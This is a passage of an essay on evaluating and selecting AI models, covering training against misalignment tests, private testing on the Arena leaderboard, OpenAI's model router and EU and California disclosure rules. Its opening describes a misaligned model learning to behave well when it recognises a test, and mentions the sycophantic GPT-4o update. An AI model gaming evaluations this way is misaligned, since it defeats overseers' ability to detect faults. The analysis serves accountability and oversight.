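Thumbs-up clicks were a weak test of the new GPT-4o because OpenAI had already used them to train it. The same problem affects tests of whether a model is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. A developer can train against such a test by penalising the model whenever it fails, or it can use the test only for validation, by waiting until training is over, discarding a model that fails and training another.

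Training against the test is risky because a misaligned model may need only a small change to pass, such as learning to behave well when it recognises the test. Penalising failure encourages that change as much as a real improvement. In the worst case, every model ends up passing, including the misaligned ones. Discarding the models that fail doesn't push any model towards passing. Some misaligned models will still get through, but only as often as the test would have missed them without training.

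Suppose a test catches 90% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The table shows the test's results for 2,000 independently trained models if half were misaligned, and if 99% were.

| | Half are misaligned | 99% are misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned models rejected | 900 | 1,782 |
| Sound models rejected | 50 | 1 |
| Misaligned models that pass | 100 | 198 |
| Sound models that pass | 950 | 19 |
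| Share of passing models that are misaligned | about 10% | about 91% |
| Share of all models rejected | about 48% | about 89% |

In both cases, a developer could truthfully report that its released model had passed a test that catches 90% of misaligned models, even though the model is probably sound in the first case and probably misaligned in the second.

Nobody can observe what share of a developer's training runs produce misaligned models, but the developer can count how many models it rejected. A pass by the first model trained is almost five times as likely in the first case as in the second. A pass that comes only after ten other models have failed is about 110 times as likely in the second case. The failures are evidence about the process that produced the passing model, and therefore about how far to trust its pass, even though they don't change the model itself.

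A high rejection rate could also mean that the test is bad. If half the models were misaligned and the test wrongly flagged 88% of the sound ones, it would again reject 89% of all models. About 45% of those that passed would then be misaligned, which is lower than 91% but still high. So an outsider who learns that a developer rejected nine models in ten has reason to worry, even without knowing why it rejected so many.

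Real development is more complicated than this example. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so a developer whose model fails will probably go back to an earlier stage and change the last steps, and the new version may have the same fault. Developers also learn from failures and try whatever they think will pass next time. The more closely they follow the test results, the more the search resembles training against the test, and the less the 90% figure applies.

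Tests held back from training can help. Adding a second test that had the same error rates but missed different models would reduce the share of misaligned models among those that passed from 91% to about 52% in the worse case, and from about 10% to 1% in the better one. A developer may still want to train on some tests, because that can improve the model. The selection record should therefore state how many versions the developer rejected, which test each one failed, and which of these tests, or similar ones, the developer also used in training.

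### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Rejected versions are also missing from the best-known public ranking of chatbots. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, lets anyone type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, its expected chance of winning a vote between them is

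1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased models on the site under false names and published only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 models shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories in that period. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

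To see how much chance could affect the scores, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Some of the second gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, since the copies were identical, but it doesn't answer the complaint. A company that may publish the higher score can still benefit from the noise. LMArena also denied any favouritism. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many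 as the system had room for, including Cohere, which had tested nine that year.

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect, for which there are now several estimates:

| Estimate | Versions tested | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singh and colleagues, summary of their simulation | 10 | about 100 |
| Singh and colleagues, description of their simulation | 20 | about 50 |
| LMArena, after 3,000 votes | 50 | about 11 |

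The first two figures contradict each other, because testing more versions under the same conditions can't reduce the expected gain. LMArena objected that the simulation behind the 100-point figure drew scores from a bell curve whose width Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) provides a fourth estimate, based on resampling 4,676 Arena votes. For the best of 27 versions, the gain was 56, 45 or 32 points, depending on the evaluation setup. Models on the live site have a median of 3,464 votes each at launch, so the gain there should be smaller.

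A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The highest score among fifty versions would be about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high, according to the selection optimism calculation used earlier.

That is still enough to matter, because the top models are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth in only 58% of votes, which corresponds to a gap of 56 points. If the models between them were evenly spaced, 11 points would be worth three or four places.

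When the versions really differ in quality, private testing can help a company find its best model, which LMArena argues is what a good benchmark should do. But the best model in the Arena is the one whose answers voters like, and the GPT-4o update showed what can happen when a company relies on that. Meta's Llama 4 entry raised another problem, because people who chose Llama 4 for its rank might have been using a different version from the one that was ranked. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to please human voters. LMArena therefore added the version that Meta had published on Hugging Face.

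Fresh votes gradually reduce the effect of luck on a score. If a company picks a version that was lucky by 11 points over 3,000 votes, about 7 points of luck remain after the site adds 2,000 new votes, and about 1 point remains after it adds 27,000. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, covers more models. It marks the score of any model that a company had tested anonymously as preliminary until there are "enough" fresh votes.

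The policy still lets companies test several versions in private. Arena gives them the results and removes the models from the site. Once a test of a public model has begun, the company can't stop it, and Arena publishes the score. Singh and colleagues wanted the same rule for unreleased models, and a public limit, such as three, on how many a company may test at once. They also object that private tests give companies more of the public's questions to learn from. In their experiment, going from one version to three raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%.

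Hays and colleagues propose a different remedy for the problem of companies openly submitting near-copies of a model. They prove that extra copies can help a company under the current method, because each is another chance at a high score. Under their method, a company must rank its own models before it knows the votes, a commitment much like preregistration. If the votes disagree with that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose Cohere had ranked copy A above copy B. If A scored 1,052 and B 1,069, both would get 1,052. If A scored 1,069 and B 1,052, both would keep their scores. Copy A therefore always gets the score it would have had alone, and the company gains nothing by submitting B. The method doesn't deal with private tests, since Hays and colleagues assume that every model on the site is public.

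An outsider who doesn't know how many versions of a model a company tried can still calculate how many would be enough to account for its lead through selection alone. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) does this for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average accuracy on six fixed tests. The number depends on how similar the versions are, as with any selection optimism. In the paper's main examples, 27 related versions were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones.

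They examined 394 leads of one model over the model ranked just below it. Even assuming nobody had tested anything in private, only three were statistically convincing. One lead they studied stopped being convincing if the company had tried three or more versions, while another, on a later edition of the leaderboard, remained convincing under every adjustment they show. Most neighbours in the ranking are therefore too close to separate, like the lender's top thirteen models, and hidden testing matters for the few that aren't. To check those few, a reader would need the number of versions tried and some measure of how similarly they scored, but companies publish neither.

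### Routers that choose a model for each message

A chatbot may use several models, with software called a *router* choosing which one answers each message. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the router introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. It sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasons at length before answering. It chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on how often people switched models, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct. Smaller models took over when a user reached a usage limit.

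OpenAI had a sensible reason for the change. Users had previously faced a long list of model names, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess", according to Fortune (2025). But many users disliked the change. The Decoder reported that OpenAI soon let them choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", brought back GPT-4o, and showed which model had written an answer when the user held the cursor over the "Regenerate" button.

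A second kind of routing was harder to avoid. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system switched models one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. By October OpenAI (2025) had changed the destination, writing that such messages from people using "Auto" or a model without reasoning would go to the faster GPT-5 Instant so that help arrived sooner. OpenAI gave users no say in either choice, though both are defensible for someone in distress.

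A paying customer complained on OpenAI's forum, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, that another model sometimes answered after they had chosen GPT-4o, and that they could not lock the conversation to their choice. Support staff replied that this was part of the safety test, but nobody reviewed whether the switch had been right for those messages. The case shows how little an objection could achieve, though a single complaint doesn't show how often such switches happened.

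On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic routing by difficulty for people on its free and cheapest paid plans and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts the number affected at hundreds of millions. When GPT-5.5 was current, an OpenAI help page explained how to turn automatic switching on or off. It also warned that ChatGPT might not show any sign of brief reasoning when the router chose the reasoning model.

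By late 2026, users of the main paid plans chose how long ChatGPT should think. When GPT-6 launched, OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* that the "Instant" setting no longer switched to more thinking on these plans, but that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". A later copy of the page, which OpenAI updated for GPT-6.2, omits that sentence, so users can't tell from the page whether ChatGPT still switches automatically for safety.

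OpenAI still chooses for its users in other ways. Someone who reaches a limit on thinking may get answers from another available model. Someone who selects "Latest" now gets GPT-6.2 instead of an older model. Free users get GPT-5.6 Luna even when they ask for more thinking. Customers can often select an older model, but only until OpenAI withdraws it, as it did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT in February 2026. When the company replaced the default model again in May, paying users could keep the previous one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

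Users can therefore avoid some of these choices, which is more than a loan applicant can do, but they can't get anyone to reconsider them. Under the 2025 design, users who switched models influenced the router, because OpenAI trained it on such switches, but they got no response to their objection. A better arrangement would label every answer with the model that produced it and, if the system had overridden the user's selection, state whether the reason was difficulty, safety or a usage limit. With a log of these labels, an auditor could send a sample of the same messages to the other models and check whether the router's choices had improved the answers or mainly saved money.

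### What companies must disclose

The law requires more disclosure about general-purpose models than it did when OpenAI withdrew its update, but little of that disclosure concerns rejected versions. The EU's AI Act has rules for these models that are independent of the high-risk rules covering credit scoring. The general-purpose rules have applied to newly released models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

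Under Annex XI, a provider must document its key design choices and the rationale for them. Annex IV uses the same wording for high-risk systems. The provider must keep the document up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing *systemic risk*, must also describe how they evaluated their models and what they found. Providers do not have to publish any of this. Under either annex, a company could explain its training method without mentioning the versions it discarded.

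The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its documentation form has an entry for how and why the company made its key design choices in training. The safety chapter comes closer to requiring a rationale for releasing a model. A company that signs it must send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, what conditions would invalidate that reasoning, and how it decided to go ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

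This is a stronger duty than anything the hypothetical lender faces, since somebody with legal powers receives the reasons at the time of the decision. But the reasons concern whether the model is safe enough to release, so a company can give them in full without explaining why it preferred this version to another equally safe one. The code also doesn't expressly require companies to report how many versions failed the safety tests before one passed, although the AI Office could use its power to request information to find out.

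California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead requires developers to publish a report when they release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or a substantially modified version of one. The report must cover the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also summarize how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

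If SB 53 had covered the GPT-4o update, it would probably have revealed little about the decision to release it. It is unclear whether a change of personality counts as a substantial modification, and sycophancy would not obviously qualify as a catastrophic risk. A summary of test results could also leave out the rejected versions. Neither law requires a company to tell users which of its models answered a message.

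Outside evaluators may learn more now that two companies have begun to let them work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

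People with this kind of access could check what a public report leaves out. They could count the versions that failed a safety test, compare that count with the training logs, and ask staff whether the test had influenced training. Whether they do depends on the terms of their access, and a company could agree to terms that cover the finished model but not the versions it rejected.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The two have similar access, but a bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't end the arrangement. METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. They can question the company and publish a judgement, which gives them most of what Bovens expects of a forum, but the only consequence they can impose is bad publicity.
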